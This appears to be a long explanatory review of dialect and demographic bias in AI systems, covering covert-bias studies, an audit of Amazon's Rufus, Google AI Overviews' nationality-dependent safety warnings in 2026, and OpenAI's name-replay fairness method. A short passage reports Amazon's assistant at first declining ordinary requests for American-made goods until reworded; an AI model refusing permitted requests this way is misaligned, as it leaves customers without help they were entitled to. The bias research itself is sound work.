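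Only 38 of the 1,743 failures to complete the sentence were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, which suggests that the profile may have confused Gemma about the task. These evasions would still annoy a customer, and they were most common with the stated Black profile. The dialect result is less certain because it depends on a single instruction that the researchers wrote themselves, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this".

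Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 14.8 million prompts, in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 for medical, legal and salary advice, and signalled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement. For each signal, they measured how much the answer to each question differed from the answer given without a signal.

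If the model associated all these signals with the same group, the signals should change the same answers in similar ways. The effects of names from different lists were almost perfectly correlated, at about 0.99, and the effects of names correlated fairly well with those of direct statements, at 0.84. African American English correlated least with the other signals, at about 0.49. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least one signal shifted the answers in favour of Black users while another shifted them in favour of white users, by margins too large to put down to chance.

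The researchers also asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. These are the shares of prompts signalling a Black user for which each model guessed "Black":

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, depending on the list | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

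OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from the dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. So a model can treat speakers of African American English differently even if it doesn't identify them as Black when asked, though its guess is only indirect evidence of what happens inside it. Reading difficulty also predicted the answers in all nine combinations, and translating the questions into African American English had made them easier to read by the standard formula.

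Hofmann is also a senior author of this study, which acknowledges that differences in dialect come with differences in register and formality. Harvey and colleagues made a similar criticism of the paired tweets. The overlap between dialect and formality also makes "covert racism" a less certain description of what the newer models do. The older models' adjectives matched racial stereotypes too closely for informality to fully explain them, but a changed answer about salary or a doctor's visit may be a reaction to grammar alone. The customer gets the same answer whatever the cause, but a company that tests its chatbot only by swapping customers' names could find almost no gap and miss a larger one caused by dialect.

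### How the prejudice could have entered the models

The best evidence that covert bias starts in pretraining comes from the oldest models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Neither was trained on human feedback, so the only plausible source of their stereotypes is the text they learned from, which for GPT-2 was the collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Barnhart and colleagues' experiments fit this account, since the base version of Llama 3 already had its covert associations before the team trained it further.

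The source of this prejudice in the training data is much less clear. Hofmann and colleagues point to web pages where people mock African American English by imitating it. They argue that developers' filters and human raters detect and remove open racism, but nothing in the usual process targets prejudice about dialect. Common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. This explanation is reasonable, but the study did not test it by tracing the associations to particular pages or training a model without those pages.

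Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *Data Caricatures*. They examined twelve open corpora and found that African American English made up as little as 0.007% of documents. In one corpus, C4, they judged that more than a quarter of the texts in the dialect might be inappropriate for a model to generate and might reinforce harmful stereotypes. The training data for a model built on C4 would thus contain little of the dialect, and a good part of that would be caricature. Scarcity alone is a weaker explanation, because the larger models in the Nature study predicted the dialect better yet were more prejudiced against its speakers.

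Post-training may add its own bias. Developers often use a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters, to decide which answers to reinforce. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English than on mainstream English, and often scored the dialect lower. The reward models also steered conversations towards mainstream English when the user had written in the dialect. This could make a modern chatbot less willing to answer customers in their own dialect, though it can't explain the stereotypes in GPT-2.

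None of these studies directly tested the effect of the mocking imitations by training the same model twice, once on ordinary web text and once on that text without the imitations, and comparing the association scores. The evidence therefore links covert bias to pretraining in general, but its link to mockery or to any one website is an inference.

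## An audit of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus

Harvey and colleagues, who also criticised the paired tweets in earlier dialect tests, tested Rufus, a chatbot that tens of millions of customers could already use. Rufus is the assistant in Amazon's US app and website, where it answers questions about products, compares them and looks up past orders. The three researchers, who work at Cornell University, had no access to the model or its training data, so they could only type questions and read the answers, as any shopper can. Rufus answered questions in several varieties of English less well than questions in Standard American English, and leaving out one small verb often made it ignore the question.

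### Asking what customers ask

Hofmann and colleagues had asked models to sentence people, which is not what shoppers use a shopping app for. Prejudice in a model's weights may also never affect a customer, and a chatbot can misread a question without any prejudice. Harvey and colleagues therefore measured quality-of-service harm in the finished product. By their standard, a chatbot should give equally good answers to questions with the same meaning, whatever the dialect.

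Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a chatbot and a way of sending it questions.
2. Collect questions that its users would really ask.
3. Rewrite them in other dialects, and vary anything else of interest, such as spelling.
4. Send the questions and define what a good answer is.
5. Compare the quality of the answers across dialects.

The standard for a good response depends on the chatbot's purpose. For example, a tutoring chatbot may be right to withhold the kind of direct answer that a shopping assistant should give.

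Harvey and colleagues used 30 questions that Amazon had published, some as suggestions when it announced Rufus and others later as examples of what shoppers had asked. They include "What do I need to make a souffle?", "Is this jacket machine washable?" and "Where is my order?" Ideally, speakers of each dialect would write the questions, but recruiting them is slow and expensive.

The audit used Amazon's own examples, so Amazon would have difficulty calling them unfair. But Amazon had probably checked that Rufus handled those wordings well. If so, any rewording might have made the answers somewhat worse, and the audit did not include Standard English paraphrases to measure that effect.

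### Rewriting the questions in five dialects

They did the rewriting with a program described in *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022). Three of the paper's six authors had Amazon email addresses. The program labels each word in a Standard English sentence with its part of speech and grammatical role, then applies rules that each introduce one feature of a dialect. Singapore English, for instance, has a passive with "give", so the rule for it would turn "The parcel was opened by my neighbour" into "The parcel give my neighbour open".

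The program covers 189 of the 235 features in a linguistic atlas of English varieties. If the atlas lists a feature as obligatory in a dialect, the program always applies it. It applies rare features 30% of the time and those in between 60% of the time.

Ziems and colleagues had native speakers check the output. Of the 92 rules with enough examples to judge, 74 were right more than 95% of the time. Errors build up when a question contains several changes, though. If each change is right 95% of the time, a question with eight changes is entirely right only

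0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

of the time. In the speakers' check of whole questions, 66.1% of the altered Indian English questions and 82.7% of the Chicano English ones were right. Only one of the 72 checkers spoke urban African American English and none spoke Singapore English, the two dialects behind the audit's clearest result.

A language model could do the rewriting instead. *EnDive* (2025), which presents a set of dialect tests, describes giving GPT-4o three sample translations per dialect and asking it to rewrite the rest. The paper argues that this keeps the text authentic, and it treats Multi-VALUE as the baseline to beat. Harvey and colleagues advise against using language models for this because they tend to exaggerate a dialect's features and imitate outsiders' impressions of how a group talks. That is a particular danger in a test of bias, since the questions could themselves be caricatures.

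One problem with Multi-VALUE is that it changes questions far more for some dialects than for others. The atlas lists 76 features for Appalachian English but only 32 for Chicano English. Many of the Chicano English questions came out identical to the originals, and Harvey and colleagues kept them as valid Chicano English. Some Appalachian questions had so many changes that the researchers thought the meaning was lost, so they discarded them and ran the program again.

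### Marking 720 answers

Each question existed in six versions, the Standard original and the five dialects (African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singapore English). Harvey and colleagues then made every version progressively less formal. They put it in lower case, removed the punctuation, and finally added typing errors, such as doubled letters or letters from neighbouring keys. Counting the unaltered text as the first level of formality, that makes

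30 questions × 6 versions × 4 levels = 720 prompts

They typed all of these into the mobile app from a new account and cleared the chat after each one. Rufus consistently gave the same answer to a repeated question, so they asked each only once.

The researchers marked each answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it had no access to some information, and as incorrect if it contained a factual mistake. In one incorrect answer, Rufus read a misspelling of "OLED TVs" as "Olde TVs" and described their vintage look. For questions about a particular product, a correct answer had to point to relevant text on the product's page, and for questions about an order, it had to link to the customer's orders. These criteria are fairly objective, but Harvey and colleagues do not report checking whether two people would mark the answers the same way.

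The audit compared each dialect with Standard English using paired t-tests, which are based on the difference between two versions of the same question, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Dialect | More unsure answers than Standard English | More incorrect answers than Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | no significant difference | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Indian English | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
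| Singapore English | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Appalachian English | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Chicano English | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The result for Chicano English is nearly uninformative because when the program left a question unchanged, Rufus received the same question twice and gave the same answer. The result therefore does not establish that Rufus serves Chicano English speakers as well as anyone else.

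Typos made the answers worse, and both faults were most common in answers to dialect questions with typos. This would be expected if unfamiliar grammar and misspelling each remove clues to the meaning. A model can recognize "jakcet" as "jacket" in an otherwise familiar sentence, but it has fewer clues when the grammar is also unfamiliar. However, when Harvey and colleagues compared only the questions with typos, Singapore English was the only dialect with significantly more incorrect answers than Standard English (p < 0.05). With 30 such questions per dialect, the test could easily have missed smaller differences.

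### Questions without "is"

Speakers of African American English and Singapore English can leave out the verb "to be", a feature linguists call zero copula. When the researchers asked "is this jacket machine washable?" on a jacket's page, Rufus gave the fabric and the washing instructions. When they asked "this here jacket machine washable?", Rufus linked to other jackets.

The same thing happened with other products. Rufus failed on 6 of the 108 product questions that contained the verb (6%) and 25 of the 36 that omitted it (69%). In those 25 cases, it searched for other products instead of answering. Harvey and colleagues call the prompts otherwise identical, but the jacket example also contains "this here".

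These counts sound more solid than they are, because the 144 prompts come from just six questions, each about one product. Six questions in six versions at four levels of formality make 144. By the same arithmetic, the 36 prompts without the verb are apparently nine rewritten sentences, each at four levels of formality. Removing a question mark from a sentence that has already failed is not much of a new test. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, here

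36 / (1 + 3r)

where r measures how closely the results for the four versions of a sentence agree. If they are unrelated, r is 0 and there really are 36 observations. The true failure rate then probably lies between 53% and 82%. If the four versions always succeed or fail together, r is 1 and there are only nine observations, which widens the range to between 38% and 89%. (They can't have agreed perfectly, because 25 isn't a multiple of four.)

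Even 38% is far above 6%, so the missing verb, or something that came with it, very likely caused failures on these pages. It is less clear how far the result extends, because five of the six questions have the same form, "Is this … ?", and the sixth asks what a backpack is made of. Rufus might have done better with "When my order coming?", which still looks like a question without the verb. The repetition also affects the tests by dialect. If those tests counted all four levels of each question as separate evidence, their p-values are too small.

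The missing verb could account for much of the gap in two of the dialects, African American and Singapore English, which made up 240 of the 720 prompts. Rufus failed on 25 of the 36 questions without the verb. At the usual 6% failure rate, it would have failed on about two, and the overall rate of incorrect answers in those dialects would have been almost 10 percentage points lower. But Indian English also got significantly more incorrect answers, and zero copula isn't common in it, so Rufus must have had other difficulties too.

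### An imitation of Rufus

Typing 720 questions into a phone takes a long time, so Harvey and colleagues also used a program to send 1,620 questions to an imitation of Rufus. This was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, given instructions that may have been those of the real Rufus, though they couldn't confirm this. The imitation had no product data, so they could only mark whether its answers were unsure. It too was unsure more often when the questions were in the dialects, and most often when they also had typos.

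On the prompts that both had received, the imitation and the real Rufus agreed on unsureness more than 90% of the time. Agreement this high may mean little if unsure answers are rare. Two chatbots that are unsure at rates *a* and *b*, with no connection between them, will agree by chance on a share of

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the questions. If both rates are 5%, that is 90.5%. Harvey and colleagues don't report a figure corrected for chance, so it is difficult to know how good the imitation was. They themselves say that Rufus was a poor candidate for copying, since its model and instructions were both private, and that anyone who audits an imitation should also question the real chatbot by hand.

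### Hostile text, scarce text or search

Harvey and colleagues describe failures that include requests for clarification, factual mistakes and irrelevant searches. Hostile web pages seem unlikely to cause failures such as a search for more jackets, though they could lead a model to associate a dialect with laziness, as in the tests of covert bias. Rufus's training data also makes hostile web pages a less likely cause. According to Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus*, Amazon trained the original model mainly on its catalogue, customer reviews, and questions and answers from its site, and added public text from the web. Amazon hasn't published the web text or its share of the training data.

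A shortage of dialect text is a more plausible explanation. Product descriptions are mostly in standard English, though reviews should contain more dialect because customers write them. The filters that developers apply to web pages can also remove dialect along with junk. Scarcity would explain why Rufus was unsure about Indian and Singapore English. The imitation, which used GPT-4o-mini, showed a similar weakness without any of Amazon's data or search software, which slightly supports this explanation.

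For the questions without "is", though, the search component seems the most likely cause. *How Rufus doubled their inference speed and handled Prime Day traffic*, from Amazon's cloud-computing division AWS, describes a separate model called the query planner. The planner works out what the customer wants, whether the message is a set of keywords or a sentence, and Rufus can't start its answer until the planner has finished. Shoppers often leave verbs out of keyword searches, so "This jacket machine washable" looks a lot like one, and a search for washable jackets would be a sensible response.

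If this planner was running at the time of the audit, it could have misrouted the questions before the answering model processed them. A scarcity of African American English in the training data could still be the cause, because the planner is also a language model and might have recognised the questions if it had been trained on more of the dialect.

Amazon could settle this quickly by checking what the planner produced for the 36 prompts. Outsiders can't see that output, but they could ask Rufus more questions on the same product pages. If "jacket machine washable", typed as ordinary keywords, also led to a search, the cause would probably be the keyword-like form. If Rufus answered it from the product page, the cause would be some other feature of the dialect versions. Harvey and colleagues suggest a related method for future audits, changing one component of an imitation at a time and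 observing how the results change.

### Synthetic questions and real customers

Harvey and colleagues limit their conclusion to bias against *text* in African American English or Singapore English because a program generated the dialect questions. To show that Rufus serves Black Americans or Singaporeans worse, they would need questions written by those people. Real customers might avoid dialect when they type to a shopping assistant, or use dialect vocabulary that Multi-VALUE leaves out. The researchers hope to compare audits based on real users with audits based on rewritten questions to see whether the cheaper method is reliable.

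The audit also stopped after one reply. A customer who sees links to other jackets will often ask again, so the usual harm may be a few lost seconds and some irritation. The harm would be greater for someone who gives up, or who assumes Rufus can't answer such questions and stops using it. Harvey and colleagues chose Rufus partly because the stakes were low, and they call for audits of chatbots in areas where mistakes matter more.

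Harvey and colleagues suggest that Amazon could greatly improve Rufus by training it on common dialect patterns such as zero copula. This seems feasible, since Ziems and colleagues had already found that question-answering models handled dialects better after training on text rewritten by Multi-VALUE. But no rule requires companies to explain themselves to outside auditors, and Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that publishing results is a limited way to hold them accountable.

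### Rufus since the audit

Amazon does not appear to have responded publicly to the audit. It has since changed Rufus so much that the 2025 failure rates may no longer hold. In *How Rufus scales conversational shopping experiences to millions of Amazon customers with Amazon Bedrock*, from November 2025, Amazon explains that it now combines its own model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Amazon Nova, and picks a model based on the type of question. It measures Rufus's accuracy partly by having language models grade the replies, but doesn't mention separate results for different dialects. Rufus also now remembers each customer's shopping and earlier remarks, a feature that the audit's fresh account would not have triggered.

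In May 2026 Amazon replaced Rufus in the United States with Alexa for Shopping, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million people used the assistant in a year. Customers can now type questions into Amazon's main search bar, and Amazon says the software recognises when they are asking one. The newer models may well understand a question without "is", but the software still has to tell questions from searches, and it now does so even for people who never open the chat window. Amazon's sample questions include "Is this water bottle dishwasher safe?", and anyone with an account could test the software by typing that question without "is".

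No later audit seems to have compared a customer-service chatbot's responses across dialects, names or languages. For *Made in America, Hidden by AI* (2026), outside researchers questioned Amazon's new assistant, Alexa for Shopping, and Walmart's assistant, Sparky, about products labelled "Made in USA". News 12 reported that both could spot labels that conflicted with other details on the product page but still recommended or displayed the products. Amazon's assistant also recommended goods from other countries but at first declined similar requests for American-made ones, then gave results when the researchers changed the wording.

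Amazon disputed the report's conclusions. Some of the report's evidence is weak because it comes from asking the chatbots why the companies didn't do more about false labels. Sparky's answer described one such choice as "a business calculation", according to Inside Retail's *Amazon, Walmart AI detect ‘made in USA’ fraud*. A language model can produce a plausible motive for its owner without any record of what the owner decided. The change in results after rewording is better evidence. It suggests that small differences in phrasing could still affect what customers get from the new assistant.

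## Google's AI Overviews and the "I'm alone with" searches of August 2026

In August 2026, people who typed "I'm alone with a…" into Google found that the answer depended on the nationality they added. Google suggested small talk for some nationalities and gave emergency phone numbers for others. The answers came from AI Overviews, a search feature rather than a customer-service chatbot. Unlike the audit of Rufus, this discovery began with ordinary users who changed one word and compared the results. Researchers call this a counterfactual test because the prompts differ only in the group they mention.

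Press reports often mixed up three Google products. An AI Overview is a summary that appears automatically above the normal search results, and users can scroll past it but can't turn it off, as Common Sense Media's *Google Search* explains. AI Mode is an optional, chatbot-like way to search Google. Gemini is a separate chatbot.

### From a Reddit post to the French press

A Reddit user first pointed out the contrast. On 20 August, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reported that Futurism, a technology news site, had repeated the searches and got similar results. The overview for "I'm alone with an African" added that being alone with someone is only a concern if the user feels threatened, but then again suggested that the user leave the area or call for help.

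Google replied the same day in an X post quoted in Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*. It agreed that the results "aren't what they should be" and promised improvements. It also said that results vary from search to search and that the warnings "aren't unique to any one group".

That night Bhaskar Mitra, who studies information retrieval, saw an Instagram post about the search "am alone with a muslim". In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* (Mitra, 2026), he describes getting the same warning, but not when he replaced "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu". Islam Channel reports a similar contrast with "Israeli", where the overview described an Israeli as an individual like anyone else.

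The French phase began on 23 August, when the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches, one about an Italian and one about an Algerian. Two days later, 20 Minutes' *Quand les résumés IA de Google reproduisent des biais racistes* (2026) confirmed that the French answers still changed with the nationality. *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (2026) summarises a longer series of searches that the newspaper Charente Libre ran in AI Mode.

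These are some of the answers. The last four come from AI Mode.

| Group named | Language | Main content of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| African | English | Lock the door, move somewhere safe, call the emergency services |
| Briton | English | Offer tea |
| Haitian | English | Nationality makes no difference to being with another person |
| Italian | French | Enjoy the Italian charm, but trust your intuition if you feel unsafe |
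| Algerian | French | Call 17 or text 114 if you feel in danger |
| Spaniard | French | A Spanish phrase for suggesting a coffee or a beer |
| Moroccan | French | Emergency numbers and a helpline for women who suffer violence |
| Nigerian | French | Go to a public place or a room that locks; don't share bank details |
| Salvadoran | French | An excellent chance to discover another culture |

In *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, Hajdari credits Futurism and HuffPost with the tests that produced the English results for "Briton" and "Haitian". By 26 August, HuffPost was reporting that the same prompts no longer produced those results. Gemini now asked for more context or replied in general terms.

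The answers in the table mostly match familiar prejudices, with some exceptions. News reports have linked El Salvador with gang violence for decades, yet the answer about a Salvadoran was among the friendliest and suggested volcanoes as a topic. For a Mexican, AI Mode asked whether the situation was romantic, friendly or professional. For a Corsican, it raised the possibility that the user was alone with a Cursinu, a Corsican breed of dog.

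### Could the contrasts be chance?

Mitra points out that the results almost certainly vary by user, location and time. Google may also sample each answer at random, so the same search can produce a warning one time and small talk the next. If so, a single pair of screenshots is weak evidence.

Suppose that 30% of these searches produce a warning, whichever group they name. Someone who searches once for each of two groups will then get a warning for the first and none for the second

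0.3 × 0.7 = 21%

of the time. Among thousands of people trying it, hundreds would have a shocking pair of screenshots to post, although the software treated both groups alike.

In that case, though, just as many people would get the opposite pair. A fair check would record every pair in which exactly one search drew a warning and count how many of those warnings were about each group. If the groups have equal warning rates, the chance that ten such pairs all point the same way is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Nobody seems to have published a complete record of this kind, and social media posts can't replace one because people choose striking cases to post.

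Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the whole episode. Testers at several outlets, working in English and French, mostly got warnings when they searched about African, Arab or South Asian people and small talk when they searched about Europeans. Random variation might produce an emergency number for a Nigerian and none for a Spaniard, but it would be unlikely to add a warning about bank details, which repeats an old stereotype about Nigerian fraud.

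Google said, correctly, that the warnings weren't unique to any one group, but some groups can still receive far fewer warnings than others.

### Three chatbots from three companies

On 25 August the French technology site Next published a comparison of Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026) reports that all three seemed, to varying degrees, to favour the Western nationalities tested over several African ones. All three presented Roma people as dangerous from the start. Saliou attributes this to how widespread anti-Roma prejudice is, but did not trace the chatbots' answers to any particular text.

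Hajdari notes that only Gemini responded directly to the bare statement, while ChatGPT and Claude gave a comparable answer only after a direct question. This difference may help explain why the scandal was about Google. "I'm alone with a Moroccan" contains no request, so software that answers it has to infer what the user wants and can rely on a stereotype to do so, as happened in Liu and colleagues' tests with incomplete questions.

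AI Overviews had already been responding to search phrases as if they were conversation. In June, *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) described a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply that read like flirting.

LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) reports that Giskard, an AI security company, tested 23 models in ten languages for its StereoTales study and found that all of them reproduced harmful associations. They included models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. This makes it less likely that a fault specific to Google is the whole explanation, but it can't show why one particular search produced a police number.

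### Repairs made query by query

Google had probably corrected some English searches before the French ones attracted attention. Drecksler (2026), in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*, a newsletter item dated 23 August, says that answers to searches about nationalities became neutral after Futurism contacted the company. A search about someone from Virginia Beach, an American city, still produced the warning. The comedian posted her video on 23 August too. Fraga (2026), in *Google corrige busca com IA*, reported a correction on 24 August, but 20 Minutes still found biased French answers on 25 August.

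This order of events suggests that Google was correcting particular kinds of search rather than whatever made the model link some groups with danger. Earlier in the year, AI Overviews had malfunctioned on words such as "disregard". Google similarly began switching the feature off for those words, and people who searched for "disregard" then saw news stories about the bug, according to The Logical Indian.

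But the delay in French could have other causes. A general correction may have reached some languages later. The French search "Je suis seule avec un Marocain" also identifies the user as a woman and the other person as a man, while "I'm alone with a Moroccan" doesn't specify either person's gender. If the software is more likely to treat a situation as dangerous when a woman is alone with a man, the same fix could work in English and fail in French.

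Later reports also describe incomplete repairs. On 28 August, the Italian fact-checking site Facta reported that some answers were still biased, even though Google had said the problem was solved (Capoccia, 2026, *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*). In a forum thread started by Abyssian, *And because I had to try it…*, one participant wrote that most answers had become milder but that some racial slurs still led to advice to call 911. A forum comment is weak evidence, though anyone could have checked it at the time.

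The Russian searches are more telling because they are all in the same language. In late September, users noticed that the answer about being alone with an Uzbek had changed from a warning to remarks about hospitality and traditions. On 2 October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported that the answer about an Avar, a member of an ethnic group from the Caucasus, still advised going somewhere crowded or seeking help, while the answer about a Belarusian praised friendliness and humour. Random variation could explain one changed answer, but the contrast between ethnic groups was still easy to find six weeks after Google's promise.

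### A safety rule, the web pages or the model

Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag, according to Drecksler. This account is second-hand, and the passages of Google's public post that Islam Channel quotes don't mention the flag. It is plausible, at least as a partial explanation. A frightened person might type "I'm alone with…" into a search box, and a developer would want the software to offer help. A shared rule would also explain why the warnings were so similar and why a resident of Virginia Beach could set one off.

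It can't explain the differences between groups, because every one of these searches contained the word "alone" or its equivalent. Something else must have decided which searches got the warning. One possibility is that the software adds up signs of danger and shows the warning above some threshold:

danger score = score for "alone" + score for the group named

Suppose a safety rule applies when a search scores above 50 for danger, and the word "alone" contributes 40 points. If the model has learned to associate Britons with 6 points of danger and Africans with 12, the totals are 46 and 52. The gap is small, but only the search about an African would trigger the rule, so its answer would mention the police while the answer about a Briton would mention tea. These numbers are invented, and Google has not described such a formula, but the example shows how a safety rule could enlarge a bias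 that it didn't create.

Those associations could come from the training text. That would fit Next's results, since the three companies write their own safety rules but all train their models on large amounts of web text. It would also fit the bank details in the Nigerian answer, which are unlikely to come from a rule about being alone. The Salvadoran answer fits less well. French web pages may cover El Salvador's volcanoes more than its gangs, but this is a guess. The Haitian answer reads like something a model learned in post-training. If that training covered some groups better than others, it could produce such exceptions.

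The bias could also have come from retrieval. An AI Overview normally summarises pages found by the search engine, and a search for "alone with" plus a nationality could return crime reports for one group and dating advice for another. The dog breed in the Corsican answer could have come from a search result. But Next found a similar pattern in chatbots, which don't depend on Google's search results in the same way, so retrieval probably wasn't necessary for the bias.

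Recent pages seem to have influenced at least one later answer. Islam Channel reports that, after the repair, the overview for "Muslim" described being alone with a Muslim as completely normal and mentioned the controversy over AI Overviews. A model trained before August could not have learned of that controversy in training, so the information must have come from news pages or from an instruction that Google added.

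Most of the answers fit an explanation in which the word "alone" made a safety warning likely and the model's associations largely determined which searches received one. Retrieved pages may have added details or changed the outcome in individual cases.

### The doctor searches of July 2026

A few weeks earlier, Google had blamed retrieved pages for another racial contrast. In late July, users complained that AI Overviews answered "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" differently from the same question about a Black doctor. Katie Miller, an American political adviser, called the response "peak woke". Google replied that AI Overviews seemed to be "picking up particular web pages" for that search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). Google added that this didn't happen for all queries and that Gemini did not give the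 same response when asked directly.

Comparing AI Overviews with Gemini is a rough way to test the effect of switching retrieval off. If the contrast disappears in the chatbot, the retrieved pages are a plausible cause. In August, however, Next found the bias in Gemini too, so Google's explanation fits the doctor searches better than the "I'm alone with" searches. Both comparisons are imperfect because a search summary and a chatbot may work under different instructions.

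The two questions about doctors also differ in ways that could justify different answers. Someone who wants a Black doctor may be hoping to avoid discrimination, while pages about patients who insist on a white doctor may discuss the staff those patients reject. Summaries of these pages could differ even if the model added no bias. Google would still be responsible for which pages its software chose and how it summarised them. In the August searches, a person's Moroccan nationality could not justify offering a police number to a user who had mentioned no threat.

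### The records that would settle it

Google could test these explanations by running the same list of nationalities through the system four times, once for each combination of retrieval on or off and the safety flag on or off. If the warnings still differed by nationality with both off, the bias would lie in the model. If they differed only with retrieval on, Google could read the retrieved pages. If they differed only with the flag on, Google could check the flag's score for each nationality.

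Google would also have to give the same phrases to the base model to find out whether a bias in the model came from pretraining or post-training. It would need the versions that were running in mid-August, because later repairs have changed the answers, and it would have to repeat each search many times to allow for the variation that Mitra describes. Google does not appear to have published such results. Life.ru cites the company's acknowledgement that language models can reproduce stereotypes from their training data, but that is a general caution and does not identify the cause of these search results.

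### What users can and can't find

Users are good at finding bias that a single screenshot can show. They noticed the bias in these searches without access to the model, and Google responded publicly on the day of Futurism's report. Users also try groups that a professional tester might omit, such as Avars and people from Virginia Beach.

They control their tests less well. In the forum thread about the searches, one participant objected that another had dropped the word "big" and changed "guy" to "man" when trying the search with a white person. Screenshots can also be faked. When users mocked AI Overviews shortly after their American launch in 2024, Google complained in *AI Overviews* of "a very large number of faked screenshots". Journalists can rule out a fake by repeating the search themselves, but they may be unable to reproduce a real result once Google has fixed the problem.

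Public attention to these answers is also uneven. The Algerian answer became a national story after a comedian's video, while the answers about Roma people became known only because Next looked for them. Similar answers about a smaller group, or one whose language few journalists read, might go unnoticed for much longer.

Most customer service biases, such as unequal voucher offers, would be even harder to spot this way. Shop chatbots answer in private, often with access to the customer's order history, so two customers can rarely send the same message under the same conditions. The company that runs the chatbot could compare thousands of these conversations.

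## Searching real ChatGPT conversations for name-based bias

In 2024 OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT requests under different names to see whether the answers changed. The outside audit of Rufus used 720 typed prompts, but a company that runs a chatbot can generate as many new answers to its users' past requests as it likes. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and applies it to six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. These models are now old, and ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a support agent, so the method is more useful today than the exact rates.

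"First-person" fairness means fairness towards the person using the chatbot, such as a customer who asks a shop's chatbot for help. Most earlier research looked at fairness towards people whom software evaluates, such as loan applicants.

### Replaying a request under another name

ChatGPT can get a user's name from earlier chats through its Memory feature, or from Custom Instructions, a profile the user writes. At the time of the study, it had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

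The researchers collected 1.1 million English requests that paying users sent in late 2023 and early January 2024. They kept only the first message of each conversation, because later messages might have depended on the chatbot's earlier answers. GPT-4o sorted the requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. The model under test then answered each request several times, under names picked at random from the groups being compared. The main gender comparison used 30 names, and comparisons that included race used another 320.

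Because the researchers supplied the names, they didn't need to know any real user's gender or race. (Names are a weak sign of identity, though, and Tonneau and colleagues found that they often showed almost no Black–white gap where dialect showed one.)

As with the "I'm alone with" searches, some pairs of answers will look like a stereotype by chance, and about as many will look like the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one from the other:

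net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

If the name makes no difference, the net rate is zero. One request in a public dataset asked for 5 project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT tended to interpret it differently for different names, but this difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". A company that tests only one wording of each question could easily miss a bias or exaggerate it.

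### A second model as the judge

The researchers had GPT-4o compare the answers so that people would not read private chats. Software removed personal details first, and the system released GPT-4o's ratings only as totals and short generic phrases, which the team reviewed before publishing. The examples in the paper and those shown to human raters came from two public collections of chats.

At first, the instructions showed which answer had gone to which group, and GPT-4o labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after the researchers swapped the groups. They solved this by hiding the groups and having GPT-4o identify which answer a stereotype would assign to a woman and which to a man, or report that there was no harmful stereotype. GPT-4o judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, to guard against bias towards whichever came first.

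The researchers also asked crowd workers to rate 50 pairs of answers for gender stereotypes and ran similar checks for race. The table compares the crowd workers' average ratings with GPT-4o's.

| Groups compared | Correlation with human ratings | Ratings that point the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 41.8% |

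The gender result is good, but the researchers chose the 50 pairs to cover the whole range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get than on everyday chats. The Hispanic result is so poor that GPT-4o's findings about that group deserve little weight.

Eloundou and colleagues also tried judges from other companies and concluded that none agreed with people substantially better than GPT-4o. That holds for gender, where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.85. But for the Hispanic–white comparison, the largest Llama 3.1 model reached 0.69, twice GPT-4o's figure, so a company might do well to choose a different judge for each group. The smallest Llama, which a small company could run cheaply, reached only 0.26 on gender.

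### Rates by task and by model

In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below one pair in 1,000. The paper is inconsistent about whether this figure includes GPT-3.5 Turbo. Since ChatGPT knew the user's name in about 15% of chats, that would come to fewer than 150 cases per million chats.

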